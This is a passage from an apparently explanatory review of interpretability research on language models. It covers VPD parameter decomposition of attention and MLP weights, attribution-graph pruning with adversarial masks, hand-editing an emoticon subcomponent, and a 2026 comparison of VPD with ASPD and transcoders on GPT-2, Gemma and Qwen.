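$$z^h_{t,s}=\sum_{c,d}\big(\mathbf{v}^Q_c\cdot\mathbf{x}_t\big)\,\Big(\mathbf{u}^{Q,h}_c\cdot R_{t-s}\,\mathbf{u}^{K,h}_d\Big)\,\big(\mathbf{v}^K_d\cdot\mathbf{x}_s\big),$$

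leaving out a constant scale factor. The left-hand bracket is the response of query subcomponent $c$ at the current position, and the right-hand bracket is the response of key subcomponent $d$ at the earlier one. The middle bracket measures how well their write directions match in this head. It contains a rotation $R$, which the model uses to keep track of distance. Because the rotation changes with distance, two subcomponents can match well when the tokens are adjacent and badly when they are far apart.

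Suppose the two responses are 2 and 3, and the match is 0.5 for adjacent tokens. The pair then adds 3 to the score, which multiplies that position's weight by about 20 compared with positions where the pair adds nothing. If the match is 0.1 at a distance of ten tokens, the pair adds 0.6 and multiplies the weight by about 1.8.

With 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, each head has 720 pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues used the middle bracket, adjusted for the size and usual sign of the responses, to find pairs that could have a strong effect. They then computed the whole product on particular texts to see which pairs had a strong effect there.

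### Attending to the previous token

One head in this layer places about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, and several others place a substantial share there. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 produce this pattern. Each is the largest in its matrix, and they are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. In several heads, their match is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

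When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference, partly because most of the others are active on only a fraction of tokens and could hardly change an average over all positions. Query 316 also pairs with other keys, so removing it affects more than this one pair. In a more specific test, they subtracted only the pair's contribution from the scores on individual prompts. This destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended moderately or strongly to them. Together, the two tests are good evidence that a single pair produces the behaviour across several heads.

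A model might use several heads to copy information about the previous token because each head can carry only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. To see whether the heads copy the same information, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions the heads read from and write to. The directions they read from overlapped about as little as random ones would, and those they write to overlapped slightly more. This suggests that the heads mostly copy different information, but the effects were small.

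Query 316 has a different function when it pairs with key 119. That key responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and a few common words such as "the" and "and", and it is important on 16% of tokens. The pair matches best at longer distances, and the range differs between heads. It directs attention back to recent boundaries in the text, which would help with closing a bracket or continuing a list. The evidence for this comes from inspecting scores and examples, not from ablations. If this is right, a query subcomponent's function depends on the key it pairs with, and a grouping procedure that assigns each subcomponent to exactly one group cannot represent that.

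### A detector for "it is" and "there is"

Query 308 is more selective. It responds to linking verbs such as "is", "was", "seems" and "remains", but its causal importance is usually high only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". After "she" or "they", it is usually unimportant, even though it responds just as visibly.

This is because the score multiplies the query response by the key response, so a strong query response has no effect if no earlier token activates a matching key. VPD's predictor can distinguish "it is" from "she is" because, unlike SPD's, it receives information from the whole text.

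Two keys match this query, mainly in two of the six heads. Key 218 responds to "it". Key 485 responds most strongly to "there", and also to "here" and "it". The same value subcomponents tend to be important alongside both keys, including one automatically labelled in Bushnaq and colleagues' online version as responding to pronouns and dummy subjects. Another value subcomponent, which responds to "there", "where" and "here", is important only alongside key 485. Passing this information on would help the model predict what comes next, because different kinds of text tend to follow "there is" and "it is".

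The detector is fairly crude. A linking verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and key 218 is important both in "it is unusual", where "it" refers to nothing, and in "it is mine", where it refers to something. Key 485 misses the "it" in "make it probable", although key 218 catches it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a better model could do better, but they don't know whether the layer comes too early for a cleaner detector or the model is too small. They also haven't traced how later layers use the result or shown how much the model's predictions depend on this shift in attention.

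Another reason for caution about all three behaviours is that the second pair of layers has the fewest alive subcomponents, and its MLP subcomponents overlap unusually often. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a possible sign that VPD's decomposition of this pair is "somewhat pathological". The overlap is in the MLP half, so the attention half may be fine, but examples from it may not be typical.

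### Building an attribution graph

To follow a prediction through all the layers, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Each point in the graph is a subcomponent at a particular token position, and each link estimates the direct effect of one subcomponent on another. If $a_c=\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the response of subcomponent $c$, the link from $c'$ to $c$ has the strength

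$$\operatorname{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}a_{c'}\;g_{c'}.$$

The asterisk means that the derivative leaves out any effect that passes through other subcomponents. For example, raising $a_{c'}$ by 1 might raise $a_c$ by 0.5 directly and by another 0.6 through a subcomponent in between. The link uses only the 0.5. If $a_{c'}$ is 4 and its importance $g_{c'}$ is 1, the strength of the link is 2. An importance of 0 removes the link. Direct effects can skip layers through the residual stream.

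Such a graph is usually too large to read. At an average of 205 active subcomponents per position, three tokens would already give about 600 points. Many of these have nothing to do with the prediction under study, so Bushnaq and colleagues prune the graph. They keep the subcomponents fixed and optimise a new set of importances for this prompt alone, starting from the predictor's values. If the prediction is "her", they minimise

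$$-\ln p_{\text{masked}}(\text{her})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}},$$

where $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the probability from the masked model, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller graph. Subcomponents that the original predictor gave an importance of zero cannot come back.

The result depends heavily on the masks. The simplest choice sets each part's mask equal to that part's importance, which deletes all the unimportant parts at once. The alternative uses random and adversarial masks, as in VPD's training, with four steps of adversarial search.

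VPD usually shares masks across many texts to guard against an adversary that exploits harmless interference, but this isn't possible with a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose masks only for the subcomponents that were initially active on the prompt, and set the other masks at random.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" for graphs pruned in three ways.

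| Masks used in pruning | Subcomponents kept | Tested with masks equal to importances | Tested with random masks | Tested with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part graph is easy to interpret. Four of its subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female. Two of these are in the first MLP layer and act at "princess", while a value subcomponent and an output subcomponent in the last attention layer move the information to "lost". The remaining two subcomponents, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun like "her" more likely. The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

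There is good evidence that at least one of the six subcomponents matters in the intact model. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output subcomponent from that model, the top prediction changed to "his". The others are less clear-cut. For example, the subcomponent that writes the first MLP layer's output is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, such as scientific text.

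Still, the six subcomponents cannot fully explain how the model reaches "her", because none of them is a query or key subcomponent. Without these, all the scores in the last attention layer should be zero, so the layer should spread its attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost". The third that goes to "princess" is apparently enough to convey the gender. The 150-part graph reaches "her" partly in a different way. It has key and query subcomponents, active almost everywhere, that direct attention to "princess" as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token.

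The model with parts deleted is also too confident in "her". The target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, so the deleted parts must on balance have favoured other words. An explanation that omits them cannot account for the model's uncertainty. An adversary can do far more damage by keeping the parts that favour other words and deleting the parts that counteract them.

The 150-part graph is more robust but also incomplete. By themselves, its parts give "her" a probability of 1.000, even further from 0.586. The adversary lowers the probability to 0.443, and Bushnaq and colleagues take this drop as a sign that some relevant computation is still missing. They describe the two strongest pathways and do not try to interpret the rest.

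Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512. The adversarially pruned graph has 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the *princess* graph, 95 reappear at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost" but not those that carry femaleness. Pruning with masks equal to the importances again leaves six subcomponents, and running the *princess* prompt through only these six produces "his". They suggest that the model treats male pronouns as the default unless something contradicts them. That inference rests on the kind of small graph they warn against, but the ablation in the intact model, which turned "her" into "his", also supports it.

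### How far the warning extends to other methods

Because of these results, Bushnaq and colleagues doubt circuit-finding methods that mask without an adversary. In the paper they extend that doubt to a large fraction of published work, but in their announcement, *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they express only "some doubt".

The best evidence comes from another prompt, `< u , v >`. After "v", the model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's five relevant output subcomponents at that position from the intact model lowers the probability to 0.015, so they are clearly necessary. Removing the same five from the pruned graph lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks but leaves it at about 1.000 when the masks equal the importances. Someone who tested the graph only by deleting everything outside it would therefore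 conclude that these five parts do not matter. This result is more persuasive than the princess example because removing the parts from the intact model, and not just adversarial masking, shows that the conclusion is wrong.

Other ablations in the same case give a rough idea of what the parts do. Two MLP subcomponents have the largest direct effects on the closing bracket. Removing one from the intact model lowers the bracket's probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model's predictions then shift towards other closing symbols. Removing the output subcomponents of the third attention layer has a similar effect, with the probability of the correct bracket falling to 0.02 while that of a round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279. In both cases, the model still predicts that some bracket will close but no longer identifies which kind.

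These results show that a set of parts can be sufficient for a prediction while the parts outside it still matter. They do not show how often published circuits have this fault, because they come from a few predictions by one small model, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not test the circuits that other researchers have found. Those researchers often work with larger units, such as whole attention heads. Many also replace activations with an average or with values from another prompt instead of deleting weights, and look for one circuit that works on a set of prompts. A circuit that has to work on many prompts is less likely to succeed by accident.

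The pruning loss also causes part of the problem, because it rewards raising the probability of "her" as high as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss that rewards the masked model for matching the target's whole distribution at that position. This would penalize a graph that gave "her" a probability of 0.895, even without an adversary. Pruning could still remove two parts that cancel each other, though, because removing both together would not raise the loss.

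The adversarial test may also be too strict. The adversary can fit its masks to one prompt, and with the six-part graph it can manipulate almost all of the active subcomponents. Some of the drop below 0.0005 could therefore come from interference that nobody would count as part of the circuit. The 150-part graph does much better, but it leaves fewer parts for the adversary to manipulate, and its pruning included the same four-step search. The drop to near zero shows that the small graph is incomplete, but it doesn't measure how much real computation is missing.

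### Why the graph is not yet an explanation

Even a robust attribution graph would leave out most of what one needs to know about a computation. For a single prompt, it gives the strength of each influence, but not the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could compute the model's prediction from the graph alone.

For example, suppose a subcomponent's response depends on two earlier responses, $a$ and $b$, and both are 1 on the current prompt. The subcomponent might compute $a+b$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. In both cases the derivatives are 1, so both links have a strength of 1 and the two graphs look the same. But if $b$ falls to 0, the sum is 1, while the ReLU gives 0. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the second rule is a logical "and", which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1.

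The strengths can be misleading too, because they are derivatives and so have the same problem with saturated attention heads as APD's attributions. The problem matters less in VPD than in APD, because VPD finds the subcomponents and their importances by ablation and uses derivatives only to draw the links. Goodfire calls the graph "a rough approximation" of how strongly the subcomponents interact.

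A full account would have to describe what happens at the nonlinearities, where many subcomponents may affect the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this may be manageable. If a model uses the same layer for two unrelated tasks, such as locating the Eiffel Tower and adding up months, strong interactions between the tasks would cause errors, so training should discourage these interactions.

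Bushnaq and colleagues checked this roughly by measuring how much two subcomponents in an MLP layer's input matrix write to the same neurons, and how often both are important and respond strongly at the same position. They multiplied the two measurements and scaled the result so that a subcomponent's overlap with itself is 1. In the first MLP layer, most values were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that the grouping procedure had put together, or involved a few subcomponents that overlap with nearly all the others. This is encouraging, but the measure, which they call crude, doesn't show how much any of these interactions affects the output.

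### Rewriting one part by hand

If a subcomponent does one recognisable job, it should be possible to change that job without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer's output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed the output of one of these so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" as the mouth.

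Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be the subcomponent's write and read directions, and let $\hat{\mathbf{o}}$ be the direction, scaled to length one, that raises the score of the token "o". The edited matrix is

$$W'=W-\big(\mathbf{u}+\alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{o}}\big)\mathbf{v}^\top.$$

This replaces the old subcomponent $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$ with $-\alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{o}}\mathbf{v}^\top$. The minus sign is needed because the subcomponent's response to emoticons happens to be negative. With $\alpha=3$ and a response of −2, the new subcomponent adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

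To measure side effects, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the edited and original models on two sets of tokens. The first was the 20 tokens before and the 20 after each emoticon token. The second was a sample from the whole dataset, excluding tokens on which the subcomponent is important. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, a standard way to fine-tune a model by adding a small trained matrix to a weight matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon without changing the model's predictions on the surrounding text.

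Compared with the hand edit, adapters trained on only ten examples had a better balance between predicting "o" and side effects near emoticons, but a worse one on text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples beat the hand edit on both. The edit works, but conventional training works better with enough examples. Bushnaq and colleagues say this was the first interpretable editing method they tried, and that choosing a write direction that avoids disturbing the last layer might help. They also call the example "cherry picked", having chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them.

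The hand edit needs no training of its own, but the decomposition behind it took far more training than an adapter does. The adapters benefited from that decomposition too, because their examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent was important. The researchers used the same places to decide where to measure success, so the experiment would not reveal emoticons that the subcomponent misses. The method looks most useful where people lack labelled examples, and Bushnaq and colleagues also see some promise there.

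The main thing the edit confirms about the parts is that the read direction picks out emoticons. Any direction that did so could have been used to trigger the new output, whether or not the model used it as a unit before. The edit also discards the original write direction, so its success does not depend on whether VPD found the right one.

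## Tests on larger pretrained models, 2026

The results on attention, circuits and editing all come from one model with four pairs of layers. VPD's developers nonetheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about" when they announced it in May 2026. In the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues more cautiously describe 67 million parameters as still small, and suggest that scaling further may require better adversarial searches and better predictors of importance.

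Evidence from larger models was limited. Christensen and Smith had decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences. In July, Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version worked on a model with 12 pairs of layers, but only for two short Python prompts.

Memory is one obstacle to decomposing a whole large model. The adversary's sources consisted of about 1.3 billion numbers in the 67-million-parameter run. Qwen-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, has 252 attention and MLP matrices. With 36,864 subcomponents per matrix and the same batch size, the sources would consist of about 300 billion numbers. Sharing sources between positions would reduce this, but would also constrain the adversary.

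### One matrix from each of three models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) tested VPD on a single matrix from each of three larger models: the first MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the second MLP matrix in a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in a middle layer of Qwen-3-8B. Each method trained on 2 billion tokens, with a target of 32 active parts per token.

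They compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), and with a transcoder that imitates a single matrix. Each cell below gives the results for GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen, in that order.

| Measure | VPD | ASPD | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test (chance is 0.20) | 0.37 / 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.68 / 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Overlap between parts (lower is better) | 0.01 / 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.05 |
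| Editing one feature (random edit is 1) | 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 2.7 / 6.7 | 3.0 / 4.3 / 2.5 |
| Editing sets of features (random edit is 1) | 0.9 / 0.4 / 0.8 | 2.8 / 1.8 / 11.1 | 2.4 / 4.0 / 2.0 |
| Match in meaning (chance is 0) | 0.31 / −0.02 / 0.17 | 1.02 / 0.30 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.27 / 0.64 |

Overlap is the number of distinct tokens on which two parts are both active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. For the editing tests, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and picked some of its latents as targets. They deleted the parts with the largest estimated effect on those latents, measured the share of the total change that fell on the targets, and divided it by the share from deleting the same number of random parts. For the last row, a judge model compared texts on which a part is active with texts on which the latent that part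 affects most is active. It gave 3 points for similar meanings, 2 for uncertain cases and 1 for different meanings, and the researchers subtracted the average score for random pairs.

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were barely recognisable in the intruder test, and deleting them was no more precise than deleting parts at random. If these results hold up, the claim that VPD was ready for larger models was premature.

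### How ASPD ties weights to activations

A matrix can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. VPD uses the model's final predictions to choose between the splits, while ASPD uses activations near the matrix. Ideally, Cao and colleagues would measure how much each part of the matrix affects or depends on each activation feature, and train for as few of these links as possible. But with 36,864 parts and as many features, that would mean testing about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step.

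They therefore build the link in from the start. An encoder turns the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ at token $t$ into a sparse code $\mathbf{s}_t$, keeping the strongest latents in the batch so that 32 are active per token on average. The code has two uses. A decoder $d$ rebuilds the residual stream from it, as in a sparse autoencoder, and each active latent also switches on one rank-one part of the matrix:

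$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}_t=d(\mathbf{s}_t),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}_t=\sum_c \mathbb{1}[s_{t,c}>0]\;\mathbf{u}_c\,(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}_t).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the vector that enters the matrix, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Training minimises both errors together, averaged over $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASPD}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\|W\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{y}}_t\|^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\|\mathbf{r}_t-\hat{\mathbf{r}}_t\|^2.$$

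The left-hand term compares the parts' combined output with the matrix's own output. This gives ASPD an error signal at the matrix, whereas VPD's signal is backpropagated through all the later layers. The transcoder in the table uses only this term. It computes its code from $\mathbf{x}_t$ and uses the encoder's directions as the read directions $\mathbf{v}_c$.

To test whether the missing local signal explains VPD's poor results, the researchers added the left-hand term to VPD's losses. The intruder scores for the three models became 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24, and the overlaps 0.00, 0.14 and 0.24. They say both measures improved on all three, but on Qwen the overlap rose from 0.18 to 0.24.

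Unlike plain VPD, these runs also had an automatic control that adjusted the importance penalty to keep about 32 subcomponents active. In the intruder test, VPD with the control alone scored 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen, so the local loss added about 0.09 and 0.04. The control also explains why editing on GPT-2 got much worse in these runs. The score for editing one feature was 0.9 for plain VPD, 0.2 with the control alone and 0.3 with both changes. The local loss helps a little, but its absence is not the main reason for VPD's low scores.

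### Whether VPD had a fair trial

Cao and colleagues used the same importance weight and learning rates for all three models. They do not report searching for better values, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning these settings for each new model. Both learning rates are the same as in the 67-million-parameter run, but the importance weight is 0.00001, a twentieth of that run's value.

A lower penalty weight makes sense for a single matrix, since less of the prediction depends on it, but the right value should differ between models. Suppose deleting the whole matrix changes the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.1 in one model and 0.001 in another. At a weight of 0.00001, keeping 32 subcomponents fully important adds 0.00032 to the loss, before the frequency penalty. That is 0.3% of the divergence caused by deleting the matrix in the first model and 32% in the second. The same weight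 could therefore leave far too many subcomponents active in the first model and suppress useful ones in the second. The researchers noticed that VPD's penalty was often too weak or too strong.

Their automatic control partly answers this objection, because it corrected the number of active subcomponents and the scores did not improve. But its target was 32 active subcomponents in every model, while an average matrix in the 67-million-parameter model had only eight or nine active at a time.

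They also departed from the published advice to make the importance predictor at least half as deep as the target model and wider than its residual stream. For GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, the predictor had 4 layers and a width of 512. For Gemma, which has 26 layers, and Qwen, which has 36, it had 5 layers. A predictor for one matrix may not need to be as large as one for a whole model. They started with 24,576 subcomponents for the GPT-2 matrix, compared with 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape in the original run.

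None of this proves that better settings would have worked. Cao and colleagues don't report the error under fresh adversarial masks, which is the recommended check, or how any of the decompositions affects the model's predictions. Without these results, readers can't tell whether VPD found a good decomposition that scored badly or never found a good one.

Decomposing one matrix at a time puts VPD at a further disadvantage. In the original run, masks fell on random subsets of 24 matrices, so a subcomponent had to work in many partly disabled versions of the model. Here, every other matrix stayed intact. If other layers can make up for the loss of a subcomponent, VPD is less likely to mark it as important. ASPD avoids this problem because its loss depends only on the matrix's own output. This is an advantage for studying one matrix in a large model, but the comparison doesn't show how well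 VPD would decompose a whole large model.

This comparison also cannot separate the effects of model size and matrix type. VPD did best on the first matrix of an MLP layer and worst on two output matrices. This partly fits an SPD critic's earlier warning that MLP output matrices might not split. But VPD found recognisable subcomponents in the output matrices of the 67-million-parameter model, such as the one for emoticons, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Distance from the final prediction is a less convincing explanation, because the GPT-2 matrix has 11 layers after it and the Gemma matrix has 12, yet their intruder scores were 0.37 and 0.20. Decomposing the same type of matrix in all three models would be a simple way to separate the effects of size and matrix type.

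As of early October 2026, VPD's developers do not appear to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison.

### What the scores reward

The intruder scores in the table count a subcomponent as active at any importance above zero, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had preferred a threshold of 0.1. Cao and colleagues repeated their test with that threshold:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
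|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local loss, above 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD with local loss, above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On GPT-2, plain VPD now scores about the same as the transcoder's 0.54. On Gemma, VPD with the local loss beats the transcoder's 0.29. The researchers conclude that VPD still cannot produce interpretable parts on the larger models. That conclusion is fair for plain VPD, but the scores of 0.38 and 0.34 are clearly above chance.

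They also chose as the intruder a text on which another subcomponent was active, whereas the original test used a text on which the tested subcomponent was inactive. The published procedure does not require the tested subcomponent to be inactive on the intruder. This matters when several subcomponents belong to one mechanism. For example, the two halves of the identity matrix in SPD's toy model are important on exactly the same inputs, so a judge could not distinguish one half's texts from the other's. The pair would score at chance on the intruder test and have the worst possible overlap, even though VPD had found the correct decomposition.

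VPD's overlap of 0.44 and chance-level intruder score on Gemma could come from a large block like this or from a failed training run. Grouping the subcomponents before scoring them would have helped distinguish the two, but the researchers scored each one separately.

For ASPD, the intruder score is weak evidence about the weights because it depends only on when a part is active, which the sparse code determines. Replacing all the $\mathbf{u}_c$ and $\mathbf{v}_c$ with random vectors after training would not change the score. The test of matching meanings is more informative because it compares when a part is active with what it writes. On GPT-2, ASPD's margin over random pairs was 1.02, a good result given that the margin cannot exceed 2. Its margin on Gemma was much weaker at 0.30, although VPD's score there was no better than chance.

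The editing ratios make the edits seem more precise than they were. When the researchers edited one feature in Qwen, 5.3% of the total change fell on the target with ASPD, 5.0% with the transcoder and 2.0% with VPD. About 95% or more of the change fell on other latents. The edits were still selective, because an even spread across tens of thousands of latents would put far less than 5% on the target. ASPD's ratio was higher than the transcoder's (6.7 versus 2.5) mainly because random edits were less precise with ASPD.

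Those figures also cover only tokens on which a target latent was active, but deleting a part from the weights affects every token, including those on which the part was supposed to be off. VPD's central claim is that such deletions leave the model's predictions on other text unchanged, and this test did not measure predictions or include other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey came closer to testing that claim when they deleted parts from the 12-layer model and checked that its predictions on other text stayed nearly the same.

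The evaluation probably also favours ASPD and the transcoder, because the autoencoder that defines the targets has the same kind of sparse encoder and the same target of 32 active latents as they do. VPD normally has no loss for copying activations, but training it to match the matrix's output barely improved its edits, so the evaluation alone can't explain the gap.

### What ASPD gives up

ASPD does not require that its parts sum to the original matrix or that inactive parts can be ablated in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out both conditions after adding each to the transcoder. Requiring the right sum reduced the transcoder's intruder scores from 0.54, 0.29 and 0.60 to 0.45, 0.24 and 0.36. Random ablations reduced them to 0.18, 0.24 and 0.22, which is about chance.

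They read this as a reason to drop the conditions, but the parts may have been easy to interpret because nothing forced them to be pieces of the matrix. With the 2×2 identity matrix again, and inputs in four directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, ASPD can learn one part for each direction and switch on only the one that matches the input. That part alone then gives exactly the right output, and the code also rebuilds the activations perfectly, so both terms of the loss are zero.

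These are the four parts of the cheating decomposition that SPD's random masks rule out, here without the fillers. For the input $(1,0)$, only the part at 0° is active. If someone deletes the inactive part at 45° from the weights, the output changes anyway:

$$\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\right]\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

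Explanations of separate inputs no longer combine either. A model built from the two parts that explain the inputs at 0° and 45° turns $(1,0)$ into $(1.5,\,0.5)$.

When a matrix passes its input on unchanged, ASPD is a sparse autoencoder. Its parts then describe which features occur in the activations, and the matrix does not determine how many parts there are. The local loss makes this hard to avoid, because any weight matrix on its own is a single linear map. A loss at the matrix's output does not measure the effects of a later ReLU, which justified the split into three rows in the earlier three-feature example.

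Another risk is that the encoder performs part of the matrix's computation. For attention output matrices such as the one in Qwen, ASPD computes its code from the residual stream *after* the attention layer has written to it, so the encoder's input already contains the output that the parts are supposed to reproduce. The encoder can only switch parts on and off, but its choice of 32 parts out of 36,864 can convey up to about 370 bits of information per token. VPD's predictor carries the same risk, but VPD guards against it with random and adversarial masks, which have no equivalent in ASPD.

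Cao and colleagues accept that free ablation may be valuable, both for protecting against feature splitting and for producing parts that people can edit independently, but they are not sure that such parts exist or that they would help in other ways. One of their experiments supports requiring free ablation. When they removed the ablation losses from the version of VPD with the local loss, the share of change that fell on the target dropped from 0.7% to 0.2% on GPT-2, from 0.6% to 0.1% on Gemma, and from 2.1% to 0.1% on Qwen. The edits were already poor with the ablation losses, but they became much less precise when the losses were removed.

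### Tracing a known circuit in GPT-2

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with ASPD, using 6,144 parts for each. They used the decomposition to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had identified the attention heads involved. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to direct attention away from that name, and later ones copy the remaining name.

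To find out which parts work together, the researchers score a connection from part $c_1$ to a later part $c_2$ as

$$\operatorname{Interact}(c_1,c_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[g_{c_2}\,g_{c_1}(\mathbf{v}_{c_1}\cdot\mathbf{x})\big]\;(\mathbf{u}_{c_1}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{c_2}),$$

where $g$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The average measures how strongly $c_1$ responds when $c_2$ is on, and the bracket on the right measures how well the direction that $c_1$ writes to matches the one that $c_2$ reads from.

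In an induction head, they found a query part that responds to names and a key part that responds to the word after a name. Deleting this pair from the weights removed the attention from the second "John" back to "went". In the head that steers attention away from John, deleting a query part for prepositions and a key part that responds more strongly to repeated names greatly weakened the attention from the final "to" to the second "John". One would expect deletions like these to work with VPD, whose subcomponents sum to the weights. ASPD has no such constraint, so these edits are useful evidence that its parts correspond to something in the matrices. However, the edits show changes in the heads' attention, not in the model's final prediction.

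The researchers also tested some parts on new inputs. They repeated random sequences of 60 tokens and compared each part's response to the first and second copies. An output part of the induction head ranked fifth among the parts that get at least a quarter of their input from that head. In a similar test with the repeated tokens shuffled, a part in the head that detects duplicates ranked first. These results are stronger evidence than the labels alone, because random tokens share no topic that a part could respond to instead of the repetition.

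Some parts may be narrower than the model's own mechanisms. In the 67-million-parameter model, VPD described attention to the previous token mainly with one pair that is important almost everywhere. In a GPT-2 head with the same behaviour, ASPD found two frequently active pairs, as well as narrower ones for names and the words that follow them. GPT-2 may work this way, but ASPD also found many parts for "the word after a name", and only a few of them mattered for the prompt. The researchers suggest feature splitting as a possible cause.

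They give another example from the MLP in layer 7, where a part that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox feeds into one for news in general. The score for this connection compares the first part's write direction directly with the second part's read direction, ignoring the nonlinear function that GPT-2 applies to every neuron between those two matrices. That function could weaken the connection or block it.

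Cao and colleagues do not report how well GPT-2 predicts text when it runs on the active parts alone, so it is also unclear how much of the model the whole decomposition captures. The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained one layer at a time did much worse when all four ran together. ASPD trains each matrix to match its own output in the intact model, so its errors could accumulate over 72 matrices in the same way.

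The account of the circuit is least complete at the final step. In the head that copies the name, a part that responds to women is active at "Mary" and makes a female name more likely. The researchers found no part specific to Mary. Gender is enough to distinguish Mary from John, but it could not explain a choice between Mary and Anna.
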